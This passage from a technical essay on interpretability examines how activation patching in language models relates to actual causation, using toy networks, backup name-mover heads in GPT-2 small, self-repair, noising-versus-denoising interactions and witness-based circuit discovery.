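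With *W* empty, this is an ordinary noising run, so noising one component is the but-for test. If noising head 9.9 alone makes the model rank "John" above "Mary", the head's activation is an actual cause of the model ranking "Mary" above "John" in the original run. If "Mary" still ranks higher, the head may still be a cause, because the dependence may appear only when some other component is held fixed. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, amounts to putting all the other heads in *W*. That choice would miss a head that works through later heads, so no single *W* suits every component.

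Denoising has no row in the table because it starts from the contrast prompt, which is a different context.

### A main route and a backup

A hypothetical network has four variables. *S* is a signal in the prompt, equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. *P* is the main component and copies *S*. *B* is a backup that switches on only if the signal is present and *P* is off. *Y* is the logit difference.

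*P* = *S*
*B* = *S* ∧ ¬*P*
*Y* = 3*P* + 2*B*

| Run | *S* | *P* | *B* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise *P* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise *P*, hold *B* at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise *P* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Noise *B* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Denoise *B* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let the effect be "*Y* is above zero". Noising *P* leaves *Y* at 2, so *P* fails the but-for test. But the backup *B* was off in the clean run, so the definition allows us to hold it at 0. Noising *P* then brings *Y* down to 0, and the effect disappears. *P* = 1 is therefore an actual cause, and *W* = {*B*} is part of the witness. The case has the same structure as Suzy's throw, with *B* in the place of Billy's rock.

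*B* has the same value on both prompts, so patching it alone changes nothing in either direction. It also contributed nothing to the clean output, so it is not an actual cause of that output.

Mueller (2024) writes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ordinary ablation finds the preempting cause and misses the backup. This holds for the size of *Y* in this network, because noising *P* lowers *Y* by one logit. But if the backup fully compensated, so that *Y* = 3*P* + 3*B*, noising *P* would leave *Y* at 3. Among runs on the clean prompt, only the one that holds *B* at 0 would then show that *P* is a cause.

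Mueller also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components. Setting *B* to 1 raises *Y* from 3 to 5 on the clean prompt and from 0 to 2 on the contrast prompt, so the injection shows that *B* can raise the logit difference. This is useful for a general claim about the network, but it doesn't make *B* a cause of what happened on this prompt.

### Two heads that are each sufficient

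In another invented network, heads *H*₁ and *H*₂ both copy *S*. *Y* is 3 if at least one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Both are on in the clean run.

| Run | *H*₁ | *H*₂ | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Noise *H*₁ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Noise both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise *H*₁ | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Holding *H*₂ at its actual value of 1 doesn't help this time, because it keeps *Y* at 3. Under the modified definition, *H*₁ is therefore not a cause on its own. The pair is the cause and each head is part of it, as with the lightning and the match. The updated definition lets us set *H*₂ to 0 while testing *H*₁, which makes *H*₁ a cause by itself. In the patching experiment, this means noising *H*₂ and checking whether the output depends on *H*₁.

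Denoising finds both heads, but it can also pick out a component that played no part on the clean prompt. We can adapt the prisoner example from the debate over the 2005 definition to a network. Suppose *Y* is 3 if heads *J* and *K* are both on, or if head *C* is on, and 0 otherwise. On the clean prompt *J* and *C* are on and *K* is off, so *C* alone accounts for the answer. On the contrast prompt only *K* is on. Denoising *J* restores *Y* to its clean value of 3, but only because *K* is on in the contrast run. Noising *J* in the clean run never changes *Y*, whichever other heads we hold at their clean values, because *C* keeps *Y* at 3.

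### One value rather than another

AC2 requires only that some alternative value *x*′ makes the effect disappear. A variable with two values has only one alternative. But an activation is a vector of continuous numbers, and if any alternative vector is allowed, almost every component that writes to the output counts as a cause. In the backup network, setting *B* to −2 on the clean prompt gives *Y* = 3 − 4 = −1. By that standard, *B*'s inactivity caused the model to answer correctly, because *B* could have made the answer wrong.

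Taking *x*′ from a contrast prompt prevents this, but the verdict then depends on which contrast prompt is used. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of whichever name it copies, and the rest of the network favours "Mary" over "John" by 0.5. On the clean prompt the head copies "Mary" and *Y* is 1.5. If the contrast prompt swaps the giver, the patched head copies "John", *Y* falls to −0.5, and the model now prefers "John". If the contrast prompt has three different names, the patched head might copy "Alice", in which case *Y* falls only to 0.5 and the model still prefers "Mary".

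Both results are correct. The head's copying "Mary" rather than "John" caused the model to prefer "Mary", but its copying "Mary" rather than "Alice" did not. A claim that names only the head omits the contrast that the experiment tested. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition in locating circuits, describes a benchmark that assigns every prompt its contrast prompt in advance. This makes the entries comparable, but it also makes every result relative to those assignments.

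### Turning a score into an event

The definition needs an effect that either happens or doesn't, but *Y* is a number, so the verdict can depend on the threshold a researcher chooses. These are the results for *P* in the backup network.

| Effect | Clean (*Y* = 3) | Noise *P* (*Y* = 2) | Noise *P*, hold *B* (*Y* = 0) | Is *P* a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y* > −1 | Occurs | Occurs | Occurs | No |
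| *Y* > 0 | Occurs | Occurs | Does not occur | Yes, with *B* held |
| *Y* > 2 | Occurs | Does not occur | Does not occur | Yes, a but-for cause |
| *Y* > 3 | Does not occur | – | – | No, because AC1 fails |

Zero is a natural threshold for the logit difference because it separates cases where "Mary" has the higher logit from cases where "John" does. But even when "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", another token, such as "the", can have the highest logit, so the model may not output "Mary".

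Strobel and colleagues, whose algorithm computes causes of a network's predictions, say the set of outputs that count as the effect is a modelling choice. They define it using either a threshold or an interval around the actual output. A bank uses a threshold if it labels a loan applicant high-risk when the network's score is at least 0.5. With an interval, a large rise in the output counts as a change, as does a large fall. If the interval is 0.5 either side of 3, injecting 1 into *B* would end the effect, because *Y* would go to 5. *B* being off would then be an actual cause of *Y* staying near 3, if 1 is an allowed alternative.

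Mueller points out that interpretability methods usually apply a threshold, keeping the components whose effect exceeds it and dropping the others from the circuit, though one might avoid the problem by reporting effect sizes alone. Effect sizes can also hide differences between patches. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a method for putting confidence intervals on patching results, clips the recovery score to lie between 0 and 1, so a patch that does nothing and a patch that makes the answer worse both score 0.

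The effect can also be an event inside the network. Mueller re-examined a circuit in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that continues numbered lists. The published circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation, instead of the final logits, as the effect. The new circuit runs from features that detect particular numbers, through features that detect lists of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences.

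One cannot simply join such results into a chain from the prompt to the answer. In an example that Mueller takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. A network can have the same structure. Suppose *Y* starts at 3, and component *D* lowers it by 3 but also switches on component *K*, which raises it by 3. If both are on, noising *K* takes *Y* from 3 to 0, so *K* is a cause of *Y* being above zero. Noising *D* also switches *K* off and leaves *Y* at 3, while noising *D* with *K* held on gives 6. *Y* stays above zero in both cases, so *D* is not a cause of the answer, although it is a cause of *K* being on.

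### The grain of the variables

Whether *P* is a cause also depends on whether *B* appears in the model at all. Suppose a researcher examines *P* but treats the backup as part of the machinery that produces the output:

*P* = *S*
*Y* = 3*P* + 2(*S* ∧ ¬*P*)

The network computes exactly what it did before, but the model no longer has a variable *B* to hold at 0, and noising *P* gives 2 whether or not *S* stays fixed. So in this model *P* is neither an actual cause of *Y*'s being above zero nor part of one. Something similar happens when a researcher works only with attention heads and an MLP compensates.

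Grouping components into one variable can make a cause easier to find. If *P* and *B* are treated as one block, its contrast value is (0, 0), and noising the block changes *Y* from 3 to 0. The block is therefore a but-for cause, and no witness is needed to show it. Likewise, in the network with two sufficient heads, the pair is a but-for cause when treated as a single variable. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they concern different variables. But a researcher who patches whole layers and finds a but-for cause cannot conclude that any head inside is one.

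The order of computation limits the choice. *What caused what?* (2017), a rival account of actual causation for systems such as neural networks and logic gates, notes that if the rock-throwing story includes time explicitly, Billy's rock arrives either with Suzy's or later. A transformer's layers are ordered in a similar way. Two heads in the same layer compute in parallel, so neither can respond to a patch of the other. Each can be sufficient for the answer, but a backup head that switches on because another head is off must be in a later layer.

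### Activations that no prompt produces

Patching a head's whole output from a real prompt gives that head a value it sometimes takes. Many experiments replace only part of a vector, however, and the new and old parts may never occur together. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius *r* centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a point at the right edge, (*r*, 0), with the second coordinate of a point at the top, (0, *r*), gives (*r*, *r*), which lies *r*√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. The paper proves that, given enough patches, patching produces points outside every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

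Averaging has a similar problem. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, a point the network never reaches.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in three common techniques. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as combinations of a few learned features. The third patches a subspace that an algorithm matched to a variable in a hypothesised program. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

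Unnatural activations don't automatically invalidate the results, as Grant and colleagues say. If the unnatural part of an activation lies in a direction that later layers ignore, it has no effect on the output. It is harmful when the patch switches on a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant. The output may then change just as the researcher predicted, but by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

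The backup network contains such a dormant pathway. Since *P* always copies *S*, no prompt produces *S* = 1 with *P* = 0, and *B* switches on only under intervention. The 2 logits that remain after noising *P* come entirely from this pathway. Holding *B* at 0 keeps it at the value it has on every prompt, so here the run with the witness reflects normal operation better than noising *P* alone does.

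Even so, no prompt produces the witness state, in which *S* is 1 and both *P* and *B* are 0. It corresponds to the world in which Billy throws accurately and misses. Ruling out every state that no prompt produces would be too strict. If a state counted as normal only when some prompt produced it, Halpern and Hitchcock's proposed requirement that a witness be as normal as the actual run would exclude this one. *P* would then not be a cause, and the account of preemption would fail. It is more reasonable to check whether the patch activates components that stay off on natural prompts, and to report it if it does.

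Some methods stay closer to natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training methods that learn which subspace to patch. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without reducing accuracy. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of simple feed-forward networks, changes the input and propagates it through the unaltered network. Every activation is then one that some input produces, but the change can reach the output by any route from the input, so it no longer isolates one component.

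### Whether same-prompt counterfactuals can be known

Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, from lowest to highest: association (whether *A* and *B* vary together), intervention (whether changing *A* changes *B*), and counterfactuals (whether changing *A* would have changed *B* in a particular case). Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer questions on a higher one. AC2 is a question about a particular case, so if patching supplies evidence only for the middle rung, it can't establish an actual cause.

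Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place it there. They write that patching supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts, and that counterfactual claims about a single prompt remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have said if its layer-5 activation had been the one it has on "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's recipe for such questions has three steps:

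1. **Abduction.** Use what actually happened to infer the outside factors that produced it.
2. **Action.** Intervene on the variable in question.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the outcome with those outside factors unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching performs only the action, because it lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require.

Other researchers see no obstacle. Asiaee treats a network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside variable is the input, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. *The Tangled Web They Weave* describes its ablations as an exact implementation of Pearl's three steps. Mueller calls counterfactuals in neural networks "easy to obtain", since researchers control the whole computation and can read every value in it.

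For raw activations, the second group seems right. In a network without sampling, abduction is trivial because the prompt is the only outside factor, and the researcher already knows it. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed carries out the other two steps, with the network serving as the structural model.

The Eiffel Tower example shows this. In Joshi and colleagues' notation, each layer's activation depends only on the activation of the layer before. If layer 5 has its Colosseum value, every later layer must too, and the output must be the one the model gives for the Colosseum. This counterfactual can be verified, but it is uninformative because the same argument works for every layer.

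The disagreement becomes substantive when the candidate cause is a concept. An example is the question "Would the model have answered 'Mary' if it had not registered that 'John' appears twice?" One could patch the heads that detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads that pass the information on, or a direction in the residual stream that seems to encode it. The network's equations give a definite answer for each patch, but the answers may differ, and the equations don't determine which patch corresponds to "registered that 'John' appears twice".

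Joshi and colleagues are mostly concerned that a method which learns features by reconstructing activations can have many equally good solutions. One solution may have separate features for speech and music, and another may blend the two. A claim that the speech feature caused the output then depends on which solution is used, and reconstruction does not determine that. They also note that patching a subspace matched to a high-level variable tests whether the match holds across pairs of inputs, which is different from following one input through Pearl's three steps.

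They are also right that a counterfactual needs a statement of what stays fixed. In the backup network, "What would *Y* have been if *P* had been off?" has two correct answers, 2 if *B* may respond and 0 if it may not. But the researcher has to choose whether *B* may respond, because no further measurement would settle it.

The positions seem compatible, since Aaron Mueller, who called counterfactuals easy to obtain in 2024, is the second author of the 2026 paper. His earlier worry was about interpreting them, because simple counterfactuals are misleading when causes are redundant.

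The distinction also affects how to read the 2026 paper's pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The study found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Language models did the initial annotation, with human oversight, and the method placed patching on the middle rung throughout. The gap is real when a paper says that a feature "encodes" a concept, but not when it says only that a particular head's activation changed the answer on a particular prompt and the researcher ran that patch.

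### Sampled tokens

So far the effect has been a logit difference, which the prompt fixes. A chatbot usually samples its next token at random from its predicted probabilities, which adds an outside factor that the prompt does not fix. Suppose the model outputs "Mary", and a patch changes the probability of "Mary". Whether the model would still have output "Mary" with the patch depends on the random draw as well as on the network.

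The Gumbel-max trick is a common way to make the draw explicit. The sampler adds a random number from a standard Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the usual probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses the trick to rewrite students' essays, records the random numbers, changes the model's input, and reuses the numbers with the new logits. A researcher who has stored the numbers can compute the counterfactual token as definitely as any activation.

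If the random numbers used to sample a text were not stored, they have to be inferred from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for sampling random numbers that would have produced the observed text, then applying them to the altered model. This produces a distribution over counterfactual texts, which depends on the assumption that sampling works by the Gumbel-max trick.

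The counterfactual answer depends on that assumption. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens, "A" at probability 0.6 and "B" at 0.4, where the sampler picks "A". If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, the Gumbel-max model implies that the sampler would certainly have picked "A" again, because the odds moved in favour of the token it had already picked. Under a model that makes a fresh draw whenever the probabilities change, the chance of "A" would be 0.7. If the probability of "A" instead fell to 0.3, the chance of picking it again would be 0.5 under Gumbel-max and 0.3 with a fresh draw. Both models give the same probabilities before and after the change, so sampled outputs cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. If the random numbers behind a sampled token are lost, claims about what the sampler would have picked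 can fairly be called "largely unverifiable".

### Searching for every cause

The exact search by Strobel and colleagues shows how quickly the computation needed to find every cause grows. It searches a network's input features, not its internal components.

In their loan example, an applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no unsecured debt exposure and no guarantor. The network gives a risk score of 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. To test whether the high income is a cause, the algorithm sets it to low and considers which other features to hold fixed. If it holds none fixed, the causal model's equations make expenses low and leave the cashflow negative. If it holds expenses high, the equations remove the negative cashflow and add unsecured exposure. The same change in income gives the network two different applicants to score, and each further feature that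 could be held fixed can double the number of applicants.

The algorithm avoids scoring them all by calculating upper and lower bounds on the network's output for whole groups of such applicants. If a group's lower bound is above the threshold, the algorithm discards the group. If the upper bound is below the threshold, it has found a witness. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again. It tests smaller candidate causes first, so every cause it reports is minimal.

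In their experiments, 68.7% of the test cases had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that gave only the first one found would usually have been incomplete. In a case study on the US food-assistance programme SNAP, ignoring the dependencies between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model.

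This is unlikely to carry over directly to the inside of a language model. The algorithm assumes two-valued variables and a network of simple layers without attention. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and if each can be a candidate cause, held fixed, or left free to respond, there are about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

The search is much smaller for one head and one contrast value. A patch to head 9.9 can't affect earlier heads or the other heads in layer 9, so holding those at their clean values makes no difference. Only the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond, which leaves 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, choices of *W* among the heads. Testing them all is laborious but possible for a network this small. For a head in the first layer, there are 132 later heads and about 5 × 10³⁹ choices. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time and keeps whichever helps most.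 Finding a witness this way establishes that the tested component is a cause, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

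## Backup and redundant components

Trained language models contain components that behave much like *B* in the toy backup network above. Researchers first noticed them in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes the Mary prompt.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, barely lowered the logit difference. Ablating a head means replacing its output to remove what it contributes. Here they replaced the outputs with averages over sentences about unrelated names. With the three heads still ablated, they looked for other heads that now had a noticeable effect on the answer, and labelled eight of these "backup name movers".

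The eight "backup name mover" heads are a mixed group. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they were the heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice that Wang and colleagues themselves called arbitrary. Only four behave like name movers. Of the other four, heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names, 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and pushes the output towards "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

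*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more detailed measurements. The average logit difference on its prompts was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

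They also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. This is the witness test from the Halpern–Pearl definition, with the backups as the set *W*. The average logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7.

The real circuit only partly resembles the toy network. Its backups contribute more when the name movers are removed, and blocking that response exposes more of the name movers' effect. But the backups were already contributing in the intact run, whereas the toy backup was off. With the name movers removed and these eight heads frozen, the model still prefers "Mary" on average, so this witness would often fail to show that the name movers caused the preference. Other components must also be compensating or contributing independently. When Gong and colleagues froze eight heads selected by their own method, the drop was 0.90.

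### Self-repair beyond GPT-2 small

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts.

"The Hydra Effect" measures each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else unchanged. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also break the layers that depend on it.

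Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network.

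Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would similarly favor redundancy.

They also asked whether the layer that acts in the intact network or the components that compensate after an ablation are responsible for the output, and suggested Halpern's theory of actual causation as a way to approach this. Under that theory, in a clear case of preemption, the layer that acts is the cause.

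The witness test can reveal a hidden dependence, but it doesn't show whether a backup or an eraser was hiding it. In a toy example, a component *x* copies its input *u*, and the output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is a later component. In a self-repairing network, *f* is normally 0 but becomes *u* if someone sets *x* to 0, so *y* is always *u*. In an erasing network, *f* is always −*x*, so *y* is always 0. Ablating *x* doesn't change the output of either network. The witness test holds *f* at its clean value, which makes *y* depend on *x* in both networks, so the Halpern–Pearl definition counts *x* as a cause of the exact value of *y* in both, even though *f* cancels everything *x* writes in the erasing network.

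Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested how general self-repair is. They ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, on text from the full training distribution instead of a single task. Self-repair occurred throughout, but it did not fully restore the head's direct effect, and its strength varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the network overcorrected, compensating for more than the head's original direct effect.

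Part of the repair came from small sets of neurons, and part from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream according to its size before the network computes the logits. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. No component takes over in such a case, and a causal model whose only variables are heads contains no variable that could be held fixed to reveal the effect. In the indirect-object circuit, however, most of the backup heads' increased effect did not come from rescaling. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors at their clean values, the heads retained about 80% of the increase.

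### Preemption and simultaneous overdetermination

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The other hard case from the theory, simultaneous overdetermination, requires two components that are both active in the normal run and each sufficient for the output. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. Several components often promote the same output, but their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. Under simultaneous overdetermination, no single ablation would have an effect, so a researcher would have no obvious place to start looking.

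Freezing a component at its clean value distinguishes the two cases, but ablating components jointly does not. In the toy network with a backup, *B* has a noising effect of 0 while *P* is present and 2 once *P* is gone. In the network with two sufficient heads, *H*₂ has a noising effect of 0 while *H*₁ is present and 3 once *H*₁ is gone. With *P* gone, holding *B* at its clean value takes the output from 2 to 0, because *B* had changed its behaviour when *P* was removed. With *H*₁ gone, holding *H*₂ at its clean value leaves the output at 3, because *H*₂ behaves the same whether or not *H*₁ is present. By this test, the drop of 0.57 that Gong and colleagues found when they froze the backup heads is a sign of preemption.

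Later studies have found partial overlap between components that work at the same time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose an ending above 32. They measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered this difference by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each MLP evidently compensates for part of the other's loss. But each has a clear effect by itself, so this falls short of the strict case, and without a freezing test one cannot tell whether MLP 2 was already doing the same work or responded to the loss of MLP 1.

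The nearest candidates for overdetermination inside a language model come from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the connections in the indirect-object circuit into types of logic gate, including OR gates. In an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough to activate the receiving component, so if both inputs are active on a prompt, the receiver's activation on that prompt is overdetermined. The model's answer may still not be overdetermined, because it may not depend on that receiver.

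### Why effects do not pass along a chain

Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, as the case of the hiker and the boulder showed. Mueller therefore argues that when a circuit diagram shows head *A* affecting head *B*, and head *B* affecting the answer, the inference that *A* affects the answer through *B* is invalid by default.

Many chains do behave as one expects. When a billiard ball strikes a second, which sinks a third, the third ball's fall depends on the first ball's motion. Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that are enough to guarantee this. Suppose *A* can take the values *a*₁ and *a*₂, *B* can take *b*₁ and *b*₂, and *C* can take two different values *c*₁ and *c*₂. Then *C* depends on *A* if all of the following hold:

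- *A* = *a*₁ brings about *B* = *b*₁.
- *B* = *b*₁ brings about *C* = *c*₁.
- *A* = *a*₂ brings about *B* = *b*₂.
- *A* = *a*₂ and *B* = *b*₂ together bring about *C* = *c*₂.

For the hiker, *a*₁ is the boulder rolling, *b*₁ is ducking and *c*₁ is survival. The last condition fails because the hiker also survives (*c*₁) with no boulder and no ducking. Ducking matters only because the boulder created a danger.

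A second set of conditions requires that *A* can bring about every value of *B*, and that every causal path from *A* to *C* goes through *B*. Mueller thinks neither set is likely to hold for individual neurons, heads or learned features. Many other components influence *B*, and the number of paths that avoid *B* grows exponentially with the number of layers between *A* and *C*. The whole residual stream after a given layer is a bottleneck, since everything must pass through it, but patching is least informative there, as the Eiffel Tower example showed.

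Theories of actual causation also differ on transitivity. Lewis defines causation by chains of dependence, which makes it transitive and makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition does neither. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens argue that causation is transitive only under certain conditions, and Mueller follows them.

He recommends reading each edge in a circuit as a relationship between only the two nodes it connects, and making no claim about nodes that aren't directly connected unless the nodes between them form a bottleneck. Under this rule, an edge from a head that detects the second "John" to an S-inhibition head, and another from there to head 9.9, support one claim about each connected pair. To claim that the detector caused the answer "Mary", a researcher must patch the detector and look at the answer, holding other components fixed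 if necessary.

A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output will omit the steps by which the network builds its intermediate features, as happened with the number-list circuit in Pythia 70M. Keeping every local dependence, however, produces a graph too large to read. Mueller suggests keeping some local dependencies and using more varied prompts to remove those that matter only for a few inputs.

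### Noising effect, denoising effect and interaction

Redundancy also explains why noising and denoising give different numbers for the same component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the relation exact. Testing one component in both directions takes four runs: clean, contrast, noised and denoised. Writing *Y* for the logit difference in each:

noising effect = *Y*(clean) − *Y*(noised)
denoising effect = *Y*(denoised) − *Y*(contrast)

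Subtracting the second line from the first gives what is left over, the interaction effect:

interaction = *Y*(clean) − *Y*(noised) − *Y*(denoised) + *Y*(contrast)

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For *P* in the backup network, the four values are 3, 2, 3 and 0. The noising effect is 3 − 2 = 1, the denoising effect is 3 − 0 = 3 and the interaction is 3 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −2, so 1 = 3 − 2. For either head in the network with two sufficient heads, the noising effect is 0, the denoising effect is 3 and the interaction is −3.

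Noising and denoising can disagree because, although both swap the same activation, the rest of the network processes the clean prompt in noising and the contrast prompt in denoising. The interaction measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network changes. A negative value means the component matters less when the rest is in its clean state, because something else already does the same job or can take it over. A positive value means the component needs the rest in its clean state to have its full effect.

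In a transformer, the rest of the network always has a way around the component, since the residual stream carries earlier information past it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the bypass. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and contrast outputs, and δ_B the corresponding difference in the bypass. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of *Y* with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

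interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

The interaction is therefore small when the component's output or the bypass barely differs between the prompts, or when the later layers respond almost linearly, so that the two changes add.

The choice of contrast prompt controls the first two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. They then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

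| Task | Contrast prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Singular swapped with plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | Same names, swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Choosing a later year | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
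| Choosing a later year | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The direction of patching hardly matters when the prompt change is minimal, but with a larger change, particularly in larger models, patching in the two directions can identify largely different heads as important.

The same study warns against testing circuit-finding methods only on networks built by compiling a program into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that ignores interactions can do well on these networks and fail on a trained one.

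### What the interactions look like in the indirect-object circuit

The table gives the average effects of six heads on 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names, rounded to two places.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | −0.44 | 0.38 |
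| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction (detects the repeated name) | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 has a negative noising effect, so replacing its output with one from an unrelated prompt makes the model favour the right name more strongly on average. Since Wang and colleagues found that this head directly raises the right name's logit, later components must more than compensate for its absence. This is the overcorrection that Rushing and Nanda describe, and it can make a but-for test badly misleading about what a head does.

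Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have the opposite profile. They belong to the part of the circuit that handles the repeated name, and restoring one of them alone has almost no effect in a sentence where no name repeats. Ranking by denoising therefore misses these heads, while ranking by noising places the main name mover lower. Using both methods avoids some omissions, but both miss a completely dormant backup, such as *B* in the toy network.

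Groups of heads interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because they then pushed the model towards the wrong name.

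Measuring pairs also changes which heads look like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each backup head's noising effect before and after ablating the name movers. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four that resemble name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, kept almost the same effect, so they appear to work alongside the name movers rather than as backups. They may still look like backups under other measurements, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and measured direct effects, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched from individual prompts and let later heads respond.

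Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose treating a large interaction as a sign that a causal conclusion depends on the prompt. This seems right, because if a head's effect changes this much between two states of the network, a result from one shouldn't be extended to the other. A small interaction is much weaker evidence that a conclusion holds across prompts. When the contrast prompt swaps the same two names, interactions nearly vanish, but only because the two prompts are so alike that the rest of the network hardly changes. Ranking by noising with that contrast would also leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, although one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the contrast prompt uses unrelated names.

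### Pinning witnesses in circuit discovery

Freezing backups by hand requires knowing which heads they are. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow the idea of a witness from actual causation to avoid this. They patch a set of components *M* on the clean prompt, pin a set *W* of later components to their clean values, and let everything else respond:

effect of *M* with witnesses *W* = *Y*(clean) − *Y*(clean, *M* patched, *W* pinned)

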